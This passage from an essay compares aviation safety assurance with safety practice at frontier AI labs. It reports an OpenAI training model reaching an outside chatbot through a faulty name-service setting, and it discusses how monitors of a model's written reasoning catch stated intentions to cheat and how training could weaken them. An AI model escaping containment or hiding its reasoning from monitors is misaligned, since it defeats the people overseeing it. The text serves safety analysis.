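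This is probably the most useful practice to borrow, because a developer can restrict a model before she understands it. But she then has to make a separate safety claim that the restriction works. Unlike an aircraft mechanism that has to prevent accidental activation, a chatbot's safeguards have to withstand thousands of people deliberately trying to get past them.

Claims that a model is contained also need evidence. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot through a faulty setting in the system that translates internet names into addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI has since added two independent layers of blocking and a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The designers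 of the training environment had presumably thought it was closed, and a list of its connections could easily omit a background component like the name service.

#### Extra verification where a link is impossible

For level A software, aviation engineers must verify compiler-added instructions that trace to no source code. Developers of frontier models can likewise add checks where they can't explain the weights. OpenAI's dissent reports are one such check. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes another, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports a former safety lead's call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before a release.

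Extra checks help most when they can fail for different reasons. Four outside assessors who all use the same tests may find little more than one would. Similarly, many monitors read a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat. A training change that makes a model write less of its reasoning could therefore weaken several monitors at once. OpenAI tests for this during training and before release, so it has at least identified that dependency.

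An engineer who finds an unexpected instruction in compiled code can work out what it does and whether it is correct, whereas an assessor who tests a language model gets another sample of its behaviour. That sample is useful evidence about the version tested. The report needs to name that version and its safeguards, because the developer may replace both within weeks.
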